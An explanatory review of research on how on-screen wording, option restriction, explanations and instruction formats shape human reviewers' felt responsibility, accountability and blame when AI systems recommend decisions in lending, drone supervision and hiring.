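# How wording affects human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

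## What is accountability framing, and where does it appear in an AI-assisted decision?

Accountability framing is wording in an instruction, prompt, button or form from which a person learns their role in a decision and what they will answer for. It matters when an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a recommendation and a human decides, as in lending, recruitment, medicine and immigration enforcement. The reviewer is the person who receives the AI recommendation and makes or confirms the decision. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation.

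Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan application. A loan officer opens the file and sees the applicant's income, debts and payment history, the word "Refuse", and below it a line of text that she must click or fill in before she can close the case. The bank could write that line in at least four ways.

| Wording on the screen | What the loan officer learns about her part | What she still does not know |
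|---|---|---|
| "Accept recommendation" | The system has proposed an outcome and her click lets it through | Whether anyone expects her to have checked it |
| "You are approving this on AI input" | She approves, and the AI has supplied material for her to use | How much weight that material deserves |
| "You are responsible for this decision" | The bank regards the decision as hers | To whom she answers, and what follows if she is wrong |
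| "State your reason, which will be reviewed" | Someone will read her grounds | Who that is, and what would count as a good reason |

A hurried officer could also misread "approving this" in the second line as approving the loan, when it means approving the refusal. The fourth line does not mention responsibility, but it contains the most definite requirement of the four.

### Where the wording enters

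The officer reads some of this wording in the task instructions, before she opens any file. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such an instruction in an experiment where participants, most of them students, played personnel managers choosing among applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group read that EU data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The group also read that they therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that "You are responsible for the selection decision," and that they would be asked afterwards about the reasoning behind their choice. Because these instructions combined the third and fourth wordings from the loan screen, any effect is hard to attribute to one of them alone.

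Accountability framing next appears in the label on the recommendation, where the same score could be presented as "AI decision: refuse" or "Risk estimate: high". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that human-like terms, such as a system's "judgement", hide the human choices about data, objectives and thresholds behind an output. It also argues that users who see a system as an intentional agent may give its output too much weight. The article is about policy language, but its argument easily extends to on-screen labels. An officer who reads "AI decision" may reasonably wonder whether she still has anything to decide.

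Each button in a decision tool comes with rules about what the reviewer must do next, as well as a label. The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC that recommends which immigration action staff should consider. According to the Home Office's account to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, "accept" means that staff find the action appropriate and "reject" means that they do not. On that account, either button records a human judgement. Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents on the tool, points out that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. It argues that this pushes officials towards accepting. The argument is plausible, particularly for staff with a backlog, but it is an inference from the tool's design. Confirming it would require comparing officials' decisions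 with and without the requirement to explain rejections.

After the button there may be an attestation, a statement that a person signs or clicks to confirm they have reviewed something and stand behind it. On the loan screen it might read "I have reviewed this application and confirm the decision." The first half is about what the officer has done, and the second is about what she accepts.

The decision log comes last. It records, at the time, what the AI recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, and when. The same click could be logged as "Refused by R. Patel" or "AI recommendation accepted, user 4417." The officer may never see the entry, and if she does not know how it will be worded, the wording cannot affect her decision. But it may well affect what an auditor or an angry applicant later thinks of her.

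### What "responsible" can mean

The third wording, "You are responsible for this decision", sounds the plainest of the four but is the most ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates several senses of the word. A person may have a responsibility, meaning a duty, to do something. They may be causally responsible for an outcome, meaning they brought it about. Or they may be morally responsible for it, meaning praise or blame would be fitting. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. A loan officer who clicks to confirm a refusal based on a hidden data error is in a similar position, unless she ought to have found the error. The sentence on her screen could mean that she must examine the file, that her click refuses the loan, or that she will take the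 blame.

It helps to distinguish three ideas when studying AI-assisted decisions. Felt responsibility is how much the reviewer sees the decision and its results as their own, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Accountability is the reviewer's expectation of having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can reward or penalise them. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be punished for it.

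Kupfer and colleagues similarly say that people can take on responsibility for a task themselves, whereas accountability often comes from a law or an organisation. Definitions of liability vary more. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, which draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, limits legal responsibility to repairing damage and compensating losses, and puts punishment under moral responsibility. The wider definition, which includes both compensation and punishment, is more useful for a reviewer who wants to know what legal consequences she might face.

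In the loan case, feeling responsible, expecting to answer for the decision, and being legally liable can each occur without the others. The officer may feel responsible for a refusal that nobody will ever ask her about. Or she may write her reasons with care because she knows her supervisor reads them, yet still think of the decision as the machine's. The bank may owe the applicant compensation whatever the officer feels, and the wording on her screen does not settle whether it does, because the law has its own tests of what counts as a human decision.

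Process accountability requires the reviewer to justify how they reached a decision, as in the instruction "State your reason, which will be reviewed." Under outcome accountability, others judge the reviewer only on how the decision turned out, for instance by counting how many of a loan officer's borrowers default. That count would miss every wrongful refusal, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it.

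### Whose decision, and who can defend it

Philosophers divide responsibility differently. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, follows Gary Watson and David Shoemaker in distinguishing attributability, answerability and accountability. Attributability concerns whose decision it was, and a decision is a person's own when it reflects their value-judgements. Answerability concerns who is in a position to explain and justify the decision. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise for it, and blame or praise is normally fair only if that person knew what they were doing and had control over it.

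Accountability is narrower here than in the definition above, which includes having to give reasons. Zeiser notes that writers on public administration often merge this narrower sense with having to give reasons. They describe a relation between an actor, such as an official, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can demand a justification and may impose sanctions. The fourth wording on the loan screen creates a small forum of this sort, but only if somebody reads the answers. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a book chapter that also builds on Watson, insists that those who hold a person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer.

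Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter. When she reads every application herself, her choice reflects the value she places on diversity, team spirit, and a good work ethic without workaholism. When she follows a tool's ranking without understanding how it weighs experience against education or treats a commitment to diversity, the choice reflects value judgements she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can exist even if the tool makes no factual mistake and its values happen to match hers, because she had no insight into those values.

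One could reply that employees apply other people's values all the time. A loan officer works under a credit policy that she did not write, and we still call the decision hers. Zeiser partly agrees, accepting that everyone relies on judgements made elsewhere and that attributability comes in degrees. The difference seems to be that the officer can read the credit policy, disagree with it, and use it to explain a refusal, but may be unable to do any of that with a model's weights.

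The philosopher Smith, whom Zeiser cites, rejects the threefold division and holds that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. Zeiser replies that the three questions sometimes have different answers. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. A reviewer who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for negligence. These cases do not refute Smith's theory, but they are reason enough to keep the questions separate in an office where the answer to each may be a different person.

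A bank can make its officer accountable, at least within the bank, by telling her "You are responsible for this decision." This accountability framing cannot by itself make a refusal attributable to her, because that depends on whether she used her own judgement in refusing, and the statement doesn't improve her understanding of the case.

### Automation bias

Much of this wording responds to concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. This bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the loan officer confirms a refusal although the payslips in the file contradict the system's income figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when she overlooks a forged payslip because the system raised no alert.

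*Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map and others when gauges moved into a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

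The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Every student with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate, so they had not forgotten the instructions. They also underestimated the aid, putting its reliability in announcing events at about 81% when it was 94%.

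Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid improved responses on the many events where it was right and worsened them on the few where it was wrong or silent. A bank that looked only at average accuracy would conclude, with some justification, that the aid was a success.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported several possible explanations for why people follow a computer: they take mental shortcuts, they put in less effort when they work in a group, they defer to the computer as they would to an authority, and they feel less responsible for a task they share with it, an effect called diffusion of responsibility.

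Skitka has some evidence that diffusion of responsibility contributes to errors made with a decision aid. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.66). But the 39 students answered after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid may have agreed with that description only in hindsight. The belief that the aid improved their accuracy correlated with errors almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59. A message about responsibility addresses diffusion of responsibility, so there is less reason to expect it to help a reviewer who follows the system because she thinks it is usually right.

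The experiment did not vary what the students read about their responsibility, so it shows the problem but does not test this remedy. It does give reason to expect only a modest benefit, because the students still made many errors despite a clear and accurate instruction about the instruments.

### Three separate effects

Wording might change what the reviewer feels, what the reviewer does, or whom others blame. Researchers measure these in quite different ways.

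Researchers measure feelings of responsibility by asking the reviewer. *Don't blame me* (2026) had participants rate the moral responsibility of the person overseeing a system on a seven-point scale. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), on people who report illegal online content with AI assistance, asked participants how far they felt responsible for the outcomes and, separately, how far they felt they were "just following the AI suggestions". The two answers need not be opposites, since a conscientious loan officer might report both feelings.

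A reviewer's behaviour provides evidence that does not depend on her opinion of herself, such as the pages she opened, the time she spent, the wrong recommendations she caught and the correct ones she rejected.

Blame is a judgment that other people make. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about a team that assesses loan applications. They then moved a slider between one employee, at 0, and the AI or a second employee, at 100, to show who was most responsible for the outcome, and again to show who should take most of the punishment. The slider measures how blame is divided but not how severe it is, so someone who blames both parties severely and someone who blames neither will both leave it in the middle.

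An effect on one of these does not establish an effect on another, and results for the first two differed in the personnel experiment. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision. Those who had read the responsibility instruction agreed more, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale against 2.64 in the control group. Someone who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that the instruction worked, but the software's record of time, clicks and page visits did not show more checking. The sample was small, at 93 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

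Professional pilots can show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Wording can increase the blame a reviewer receives without changing how she reviews. Suppose the bank replaces "Accept recommendation" with "You are responsible for this decision" and the loan officer goes on clicking exactly as before. When a wrongly refused applicant complains, the complaints department will find her name beside the new sentence and may well blame her more, even though she made the decision the same way.

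## Do people feel less responsible when an AI has recommended the decision?

Whether people feel less responsible depends on what the AI's recommendation is compared with. A loan officer who confirms an AI system's refusal probably feels less responsible for it than if she had decided alone. It is much less clear whether she feels more or less responsible than if a colleague had recommended it. Most of the experiments made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to disagree.

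### Sharing a decision with a machine

One reason to think they do is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied among people. Darley and Latané proposed it in 1968 to explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reviews later studies. In one, groups of two to eight people completed a task and then divided 100 responsibility points among their members. People in bigger groups gave themselves fewer points. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since an even split gives each member 50 points in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight.

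People also behave differently when they share a decision. In a game about dividing money, 26% of people deciding alone chose the selfish split, compared with 65% when two people had to agree to it. If a computer can take the place of the second person, a reviewer using an AI system might feel and act like a member of a group.

### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, applied this worry to computer interfaces, mainly those of weapons and medical systems. She argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from the harm they do. Roughly, her argument is that a screen hides the consequences, and its users come to see the computer as an independent agent or even a legitimate authority. They can then tell themselves that the computer made the decision, and they stop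 regarding themselves as accountable for it.

Some data support the first two steps. Cummings illustrates the effect of distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when that person was in a remote location. To show that people tend to see computers as agents, she cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an earlier report by the researcher behind those interviews, in which 83% of students attributed decision-making, intention or some other aspect of agency to the computer, but only 21% held it morally responsible for wrongdoing.

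The rest is analogy or conjecture. Cummings points to missiles that can hit a target over 1,000 miles away, and to a military historian's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from a great distance. Her medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. She imagines staff saying that the computer, not they, decided to turn off life support, but she gives no case of this happening. She also criticises a military planning tool for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She suggests the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning, but she offers no measurement of this.

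Milgram's result is the best evidence here, but it concerns distance from the victim. No computer advised his participants, and the figures measure obedience, not how responsible people felt. A loan officer is equally far from the applicant whether or not her screen shows a recommendation, so distance could create a moral buffer even if AI advice added nothing to it. Cummings acknowledges this gap, writing that researchers understand much less about the loss of moral responsibility through interfaces than about loafing in groups, and she calls for more research on it.

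### Feeling in control

Later experiments measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the cause of an event, which is close to felt responsibility. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people steered a simulated aircraft around other traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second, the system chose the heading and the participant did the rest. At the third, the system also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest, the participant only watched.

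After each block of nine trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with each step up in automation, and so did an indirect measure called intentional binding. This measure is based on the finding that the gap between an action and its effect seems shorter when the action was deliberate. Participants estimated the time between the button press and the message reporting the result, and their estimates grew longer as automation increased, except when the real delay was 0.75 seconds.

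The third level is the closest to clicking "Accept recommendation". At that level, people felt less like the cause than when they had chosen the heading themselves. *Don't blame me*, an experiment on overseeing drones, also found that people felt less responsible when they had only one action to select. But the participants in the simulator did contribute less when the system chose the heading, so their lower ratings may be accurate. Their actions also couldn't hurt anyone, so the simulator experiment is a better guide to feelings of control than to guilt.

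An AI system might also reduce people's sense of agency just by being able to act. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested this in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, which reports two online experiments with 123 and 102 participants. Dolan (2026) explains in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that participants had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and they lost points. They reported less control when "Bobby", a smiling digital face, could also stop the shape than when they worked alone. When Bobby could only watch, their ratings were the same as when they worked alone. This suggests that a friendly avatar on the loan screen would matter less than whether the system can close the case by itself.

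In these experiments, intentional binding instead grew stronger when Bobby could act. The researchers suggest that people track their own actions more closely when they need to tell them apart from a partner's. That may be right, but intentional binding is a poor implicit measure of responsibility, because it fell with automation in the flight simulator and rose with an artificial partner here.

Unlike the study by Le and colleagues, the doctoral thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* included a human partner. In its first three experiments, participants were told that their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer, and they reported less control with each kind of partner than without one. The type of machine may still matter for indirect measures of agency. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*,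 28 people shared a task with a human, a humanoid robot or a plain servomotor, and their sense of agency dropped sharply with the servomotor.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of the field, says that people who act on coercive orders have a weaker sense of agency and concludes that their sense of responsibility inevitably falls with it. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because a loan officer may feel that an AI system leaves her little control and still feel bad about the applicant.

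### Advice as an excuse for bias

In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study from MIT, participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had provided input. AI input lowered responsibility to about the same level as input from a human adviser did, even though participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas.

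This fits diffusion of responsibility well, with about as much responsibility shifting to the machine as would shift to a human adviser. But the participants were judging somebody else. They may have excused a biased judge who had advice from an algorithm without feeling any less responsible for their own decisions. The study is evidence about what people accept as an excuse, but only indirect evidence about how responsible they feel.

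### When the teammate is an AI

The evidence that people don't feel less responsible comes from four experiments that Nyilasy and colleagues reported in April 2026 in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Participants used a 0-to-100 slider to divide responsibility for a loan team's mistake between an employee and an AI or human teammate. An audit had found the team responsible, but nothing showed which member had caused the mistake. In some conditions participants imagined being the human on the team, and in others they judged another employee.

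| Study and participants | The mistake | Whose share | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified financial information | Another employee's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| 2 (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
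| 3 (296) | Loans that clients could not afford | Participant's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |
| 4 (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |

The human's share of responsibility was higher every time the teammate was an AI. (The paper's overview gives the largest difference as 14.17 points, but the averages in its text give 13.17, which also fits its overall estimate for that study.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference, even between misnumbering a file and falsifying a client's finances. In the fourth study, people assigned less responsibility to themselves than to "Jo", an employee they read about. The AI teammate raised both shares by a similar amount, so a wish to protect themselves lowered the share people accepted but didn't remove the AI's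 effect.

The first study is the weakest of the four. Its difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058) in a check that also accounted for which end of the slider was labelled "You". Participants with an AI teammate still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, though this was less than others gave a human colleague.

### Why the human's share goes up

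The researchers' explanation is that people see the AI as lacking autonomy. It works within instructions and limits set by others, so people see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. Similarly, people usually blame an employee who followed orders less than one who acted freely.

To test this, the second study had participants rate which team member had more freedom, independence and choice in the work, again on sliders between the two. The human scored about 70 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with another human. A statistical analysis estimated that perceived autonomy, as measured by these ratings, explained 5.33 points of the 12.15-point effect on responsibility, which is less than half even on the paper's own analysis.

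The third study tested a rival explanation, that working with an AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth and they take responsibility to compensate. Participants with an AI teammate did not report feeling significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility, not more as this explanation predicts. The fourth study tested whether people excuse the AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants rated the AI lower than a human on items such as telling right from wrong and making plans, but these ratings did not significantly predict how much responsibility people assigned once the analysis controlled for the type of teammate.

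These tests are sensible, but they favoured autonomy over the other explanations, threat and mind. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider they had just used for responsibility, so those who had moved the first slider towards the human might have moved the second the same way to be consistent. They rated threat and mind on separate seven-point scales. The researchers also measured autonomy but did not vary it. A better test would give some participants an AI with authority to act alone and others an AI that can only advise, then check whether the human's share of responsibility is lower in the first group.

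### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. The flight simulator study and the experiments with Bobby compared having a machine's help with doing more of the work oneself or working alone. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, and nobody in their studies worked alone. An AI could therefore still make people feel less responsible than they would alone, as long as a human teammate would reduce the feeling more.

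The slider also measures only the share of responsibility assigned to each party, not the level. The invented numbers below show how a loan officer might rate herself and her partner on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| How she decides | Her own responsibility | Her partner's responsibility | Her share on a slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90 | No partner | No slider |
| With an AI system | 70 | 45 | 61 |
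| With a human colleague | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Her share with the AI is 70 out of 115, or about 61%. She feels less responsible with the AI than alone, as diffusion of responsibility predicts, but she also takes 11 percentage points more of the blame with the AI than with a colleague, which is about the same difference as in the four studies.

The slider could show this gap even if she felt no more responsible with the AI than with her colleague. If she rated her own responsibility at 60 in both cases and the AI's at only 38, her share with the AI would still be 61. It would be higher than her share with her colleague only because she thinks a machine can't carry much blame.

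Kirchkamp and Strobel tested all three arrangements with 399 participants and real money. A person deciding alone could take €12 and leave another participant €2, or give them both €10. In the shared versions, two deciders also got €12 each from the selfish option, but only if both chose it. The second decider was either a human or a computer that chose the selfish option as often as people had in an earlier session. Before learning the outcome, participants rated how responsible they felt for it from 0 to 100, rather than what share of the responsibility was theirs.

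People deciding alone rated their responsibility for the outcome about 14 points higher than people paired with a human. People paired with a computer rated theirs 2.35 points lower than people paired with a human, a difference that could easily be chance (the confidence interval runs from 8.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher). Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with the computer, partly because a computer cannot choose freely, but the ratings did not support this. Neither guilt ratings nor the number of selfish choices differed significantly between any of the arrangements.

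This result supports the claim that people feel less responsible than when working alone, but not the order of the last two rows in the invented table. It comes from only one experiment, with about 61 active deciders in each arrangement, and the experiment's results have been reported differently. An earlier conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), also titled *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The computer also cast a vote and gave no advice. Because it copied the choices of earlier players, participants may have thought of it as indirectly human.

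The bank studies are similarly hard to apply to the loan screen. Their participants read that "the team" was responsible for evaluating the loans, which is itself accountability framing and gives the AI the same job as the human. A loan officer's position is different because the system only recommends and she decides. When the AI is an adviser, the difference between the responsibility people assign to it and to a human seems much smaller. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers assigned a human adviser only two to three points more responsibility than an AI adviser when the decision-maker had followed the advice.

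Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies imagined the mistake and had no job or reputation to lose. A real employee facing an audit might be much more eager to blame the software. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The results were consistent across about 1,800 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the data are public, but a preregistered replication would still be useful. The researchers point out that if the effect holds up at work, employers who tell staff to "own the outcome" may be trying to increase a sense of responsibility that the AI's presence has already increased.

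### What a decisive experiment would compare

A decisive experiment would randomly assign working loan officers to decide alone, with recommendations labelled as coming from an AI, or with the same recommendations, errors included, labelled as coming from a colleague. All three groups would need the same loan files and the same wording about who is accountable for the decision. Officers would rate their own responsibility and any adviser's on separate scales, before and after learning how the decision turned out, and their decisions would need to have real consequences.

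The experiment would also need to be larger than Kirchkamp and Strobel's. Judging by the spread of answers in their study, it would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in felt responsibility. A similar drop in both advised groups would suggest ordinary diffusion of responsibility, whereas a difference between them would mean that the word "AI" on the label itself affects how responsible people feel.

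## Does the way the choice is presented change whose decision it seems to be?

A loan screen can offer the officer several outcomes or only one, give reasons or none, and show the AI's recommendation before or after she has decided. The number of options seems to affect how responsible people feel, but mainly when only one is left. The experiments on explanations, instructions and timing mostly measured behaviour, such as how often people accepted bad advice, and provide less evidence about whose decision it seemed to be.

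### From six options to one

*Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. Towards the end of each flight, a sound signalled trouble, such as bad weather, a broken propeller or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, including flying higher, flying left and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

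Participants could always see all six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the one action that would save the drone was always selectable. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

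People whom the AI left with only one of six selectable actions felt less responsible for the crash than people left with two, four or all six. Ratings did not differ significantly among those other three groups. The paper gives test statistics and box plots but no group averages, so the size of the drop is less clear.

It is less clear whether people in the single-option group, who felt less responsible themselves, held the AI more responsible. According to the paper's abstract, judgements about the AI did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ.

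People with six options felt more responsible for the last crash than people with one, even though no action could have prevented it. This suggests that feeling responsible depends on how much choice people seem to have, whether or not that choice could change the outcome.

The groups also reached the last flight with different experiences. Anyone who had kept accepting the single option had seen it work nine times in a row, while most people in the other groups had probably crashed a drone or two through their own mistakes. The first group could easily have seen the final crash as the system's failure, and the others as one more mistake of their own. As in Berberian and colleagues' aircraft experiment, the lower ratings may also be partly accurate, because people with one option had decided less for themselves.

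### What the restriction bought

Decisions were more accurate only in the single-option group. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), shows that the design guaranteed this, because the single option was correct on all nine flights that counted towards accuracy. A participant who clicked it without looking at the video would have scored 100%. If the AI system had sometimes been wrong, that participant would have accepted its errors.

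People with two options did not do significantly better than people with six, which is surprising because guessing alone would be right half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. The reason is probably which options were removed. The experimenters kept the correct action and the wrong ones that people had picked most often in a previous study, so the AI mostly blocked mistakes that few people would have made. Narrowing the choice may have helped a little at first. In one analysis in the earlier report, the six-option group was about 15 percentage points behind the two-option group early in the task.

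People with one option also decided faster and felt less free to make their own decisions. They found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did, and less demanding than people with four or six. The gap in perceived freedom grew over the ten flights. A loan officer confirms far more than ten recommendations, so a short experiment could understate the effect on her.

The researchers say that restricting choices can make decisions safer but can also undermine the responsibility that was a reason for involving a human. They suggest that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, which seems sensible. However, none of the four designs achieved both aims. People given two options still felt responsible but were not reliably more accurate, while people given one were more accurate but felt less responsible. The researchers also ask whether the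 law should require human oversight where human involvement brings no real benefit.

### Pseudo-choices

A pseudo-choice is an option that a person can select but that gives them no real way to improve the outcome. In the drone experiment, rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice, because it left the drone in trouble. People rarely did this in the experiment's roughly 2,800 decisions. The paper's counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, although its discussion gives 44.

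The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that people still appear to have a choice. On the last flight, participants felt responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented, which suggests that pseudo-choices could make people feel responsible. A bank could similarly give its officers a "Refer for further review" button when nobody reads the referrals. If an officer didn't press it, both she and the complaints department might blame her for a wrongful refusal. The paper cites an argument by Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

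The paper says that if an AI system left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and holding the human responsible would be unreasonable. This example is harder to apply, because the two-option group had one action that worked and one that did not on each of the first nine flights. Responsibility probably depends on whether the bad option is obviously bad. Choosing between landing and flying into a tree takes almost no judgement, unlike choosing between two plausible manoeuvres.

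To tell whether a reviewer has a real choice, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a competent reviewer could have a reason to select each option, and whether selecting it would change what happens, than to count the buttons. The loan screen's "Accept" and "Reject" buttons look like the single-option condition, but rejecting a refusal may get the applicant a loan, whereas rejecting the only available action in the drone scenario changed nothing. "Reject" would become a pseudo-choice if another system routinely reversed the officer's rejections, or if her workload left her no time to justify one.

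### Giving reasons with the recommendation

Explanations may help a reviewer make a decision her own, because she can compare the AI's reasons with what she knows. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations might also make the decision less her own. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, and compared each person's initial judgement with the final decision after the AI's advice. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

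The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its input data so that it was wrong on half the cars. Participants received no feedback. On average, each participant changed about one correct answer to match the AI's wrong one, and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following the AI.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how explanations might lead to those harmful switches.

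| Link in the model | Estimate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations and finding the AI more transparent | 0.192 | Experimental comparison |
| Finding the AI transparent and making harmful switches | −0.255 | Association |
| Finding the AI transparent and trusting its competence | 0.796 | Association |
| Finding the AI transparent and giving it responsibility for the outcome | 0.664 | Association |
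| Trusting the AI's competence and making harmful switches | 0.265 | Association |
| Giving the AI responsibility and making harmful switches | 0.327 | Association |

Multiplying the links along each path gives 0.211 for the path through trust and 0.217 for the path through responsibility, a total of 0.428. The direct link between transparency and harmful switches is −0.255, which leaves a net 0.173. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and overall they made more harmful switches, although the direct link alone would predict fewer.

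This supports a worry about explanations, but it does not show that the explanations themselves led people to accept more false advice. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment varied only whether participants saw explanations. Participants rated trust, transparency and responsibility themselves, and those who gave high ratings may have differed in other ways.

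The responsibility ratings have the same weakness as those in Skitka's flight simulator study, because participants gave them after the task. Someone who had just changed three answers to match the AI would be right to agree that "this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation."

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A list of influential features does not make a car's price much easier to check. On the loan screen, "Income: £1,900, from the March payslip" would probably help the officer more than "Low income lowered the score", because she can check the figure against the payslip.

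### Stating a rule or setting a goal

Before the officer sees any recommendation, someone at the bank has told the system what to aim for. That person can also distance themselves from the result, especially if the instruction is vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how the form of the instruction affects cheating.

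Participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the numbers they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting ten sixes would have earned an extra 25 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant specified | Honest participants | 95% interval, study 1 | 95% interval, study 2 |
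|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

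The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801, and people in its delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the table's figures for the programs in that study come from those who did.

The researchers' explanation is that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to make it, whereas writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" means spelling out the lie. Even writing rules made people less honest than reporting the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

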